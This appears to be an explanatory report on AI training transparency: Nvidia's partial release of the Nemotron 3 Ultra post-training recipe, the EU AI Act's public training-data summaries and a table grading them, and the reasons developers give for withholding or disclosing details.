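The public guide, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, is still unusually detailed. It provides seven data files covering two phases of mixed RL, four specialist teachers and one round of distillation. It also includes batch sizes, learning rates, the names of the judge models, and reward settings that few developers publish in such detail. For example, Nvidia cut the weight of the length penalty from 0.15 to 0.08 in the second phase of mixed RL.

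Nvidia used more than ten teachers, whereas the public version has only the general model and specialists for instruction following, chat, reasoning and software engineering. It has no separate teachers for web search or office work, which were among the areas that gained most from Nvidia's first merge. It also lacks the specialist in resisting prompt injection. Leaving out the second cycle probably matters less, since most of the improvement came from the first.

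A team with enough computing power could train its own replacements. Nvidia's default setup for mixed RL uses 256 machines with four GPUs each. Training the software-engineering teacher also requires a separate test environment for each of about 7,800 tasks, which the team would have to rebuild for Nvidia's processors.

Licences add more work. Nvidia left placeholders for mathematics problems from two outside datasets. A script restores the problems from the original sources, but users must check that the licences allow their intended use. The data for extending the model's context to a million tokens are not public. A team that worked around these gaps would have a similar model, but couldn't use it to verify each of Nvidia's reported gains. Nvidia describes its single pass as "a runnable reference for the mechanics".

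### Training data under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists three duties for all providers of general-purpose models: drawing up technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of training content. The documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model, but it goes to regulators on request and is not made public. Providers of open models must also publish the summary.

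The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary should cover data used in "all stages of the model training, from pre ...", including alignment and fine-tuning. Providers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's template doesn't require separate figures for each stage or the exact mix of sources. Providers choose one of three size ranges for each type of data, and the top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". R1's 800,000 SFT examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.04% of that threshold. A developer could replace its entire SFT dataset without changing the size it reports. The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets about how providers select data and train models.

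The rules on synthetic data are more useful for understanding post-training, because providers must name any marketed general-purpose models that generated the data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also lists unnamed specialised internal and third-party models that may have generated examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. Experienced professionals helped create data representing real office work, and OpenAI used data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex. The summary discloses more than the training section of Astra's system card, but it doesn't give amounts for these sources or link them to training stages.

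Providers that continue training a model after release must also update their training data summary every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A company that significantly modifies another developer's model reports only the data it used for the modification, so a reader may need two summaries to trace one model.

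Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, present a method for assessing these summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* applies it, with grades from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
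| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Glimmer | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The Lab found 80 summaries, including one for Claude Opus 5.5 that it is still evaluating. In a preliminary analysis, it identified another 46 models that need a summary but don't appear to have one.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises vague wording, such as a statement that a company "may use" a filter. It also objects to Google's single document for a whole family of models, because this hides differences in how Google trained them.

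DeepSeek-V4's grade is lower than Astra's, although DeepSeek has published far more about its pipeline. The grades are for the EU summary, which mainly helps copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer may have used. A developer could therefore get the top grade without describing any of the rewards it used in training.

The legal duty seems to have had some effect. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published no meaningful summaries for their new models. All three had published some by August 2026, when enforcement began.

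### Reasons to withhold and to disclose

Competition is the strongest commercial reason for secrecy. A rival can copy a data mix or reward formula for much less than it cost to find, and a list of failed runs would save the rival from repeating them. Nvidia has less to lose than most developers, since it sells the chips used for this kind of training. The index results are consistent with some competitive pressure. IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

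The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold some data. Publishing the attacks used in safety training would help an attacker look for ones the model hasn't seen, and publishing tasks that teach a model to break into computers could help someone else train a model to do the same. But the number of rounds and the compute used in each stage are of almost no use to an attacker, so this risk isn't a good reason to withhold them.

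Licences and privacy can also prevent a developer from releasing documents or users' conversations, but the developer can still describe them. Open Future (2024) argues that copyright and data protection make transparency about training data more necessary, because people can't enforce their rights unless they know that their work or personal data has been used. It accepts that developers can't share everything, but rejects trade secrecy as a blanket excuse. The Commission adds that disclosure helps researchers study a model's limitations and helps companies find out whether others have used their models for distillation.

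Scores after each stage would be among the easiest results to disclose. A developer that has saved its checkpoints can test them for a small fraction of the cost of training, and the scores reveal none of the training data.
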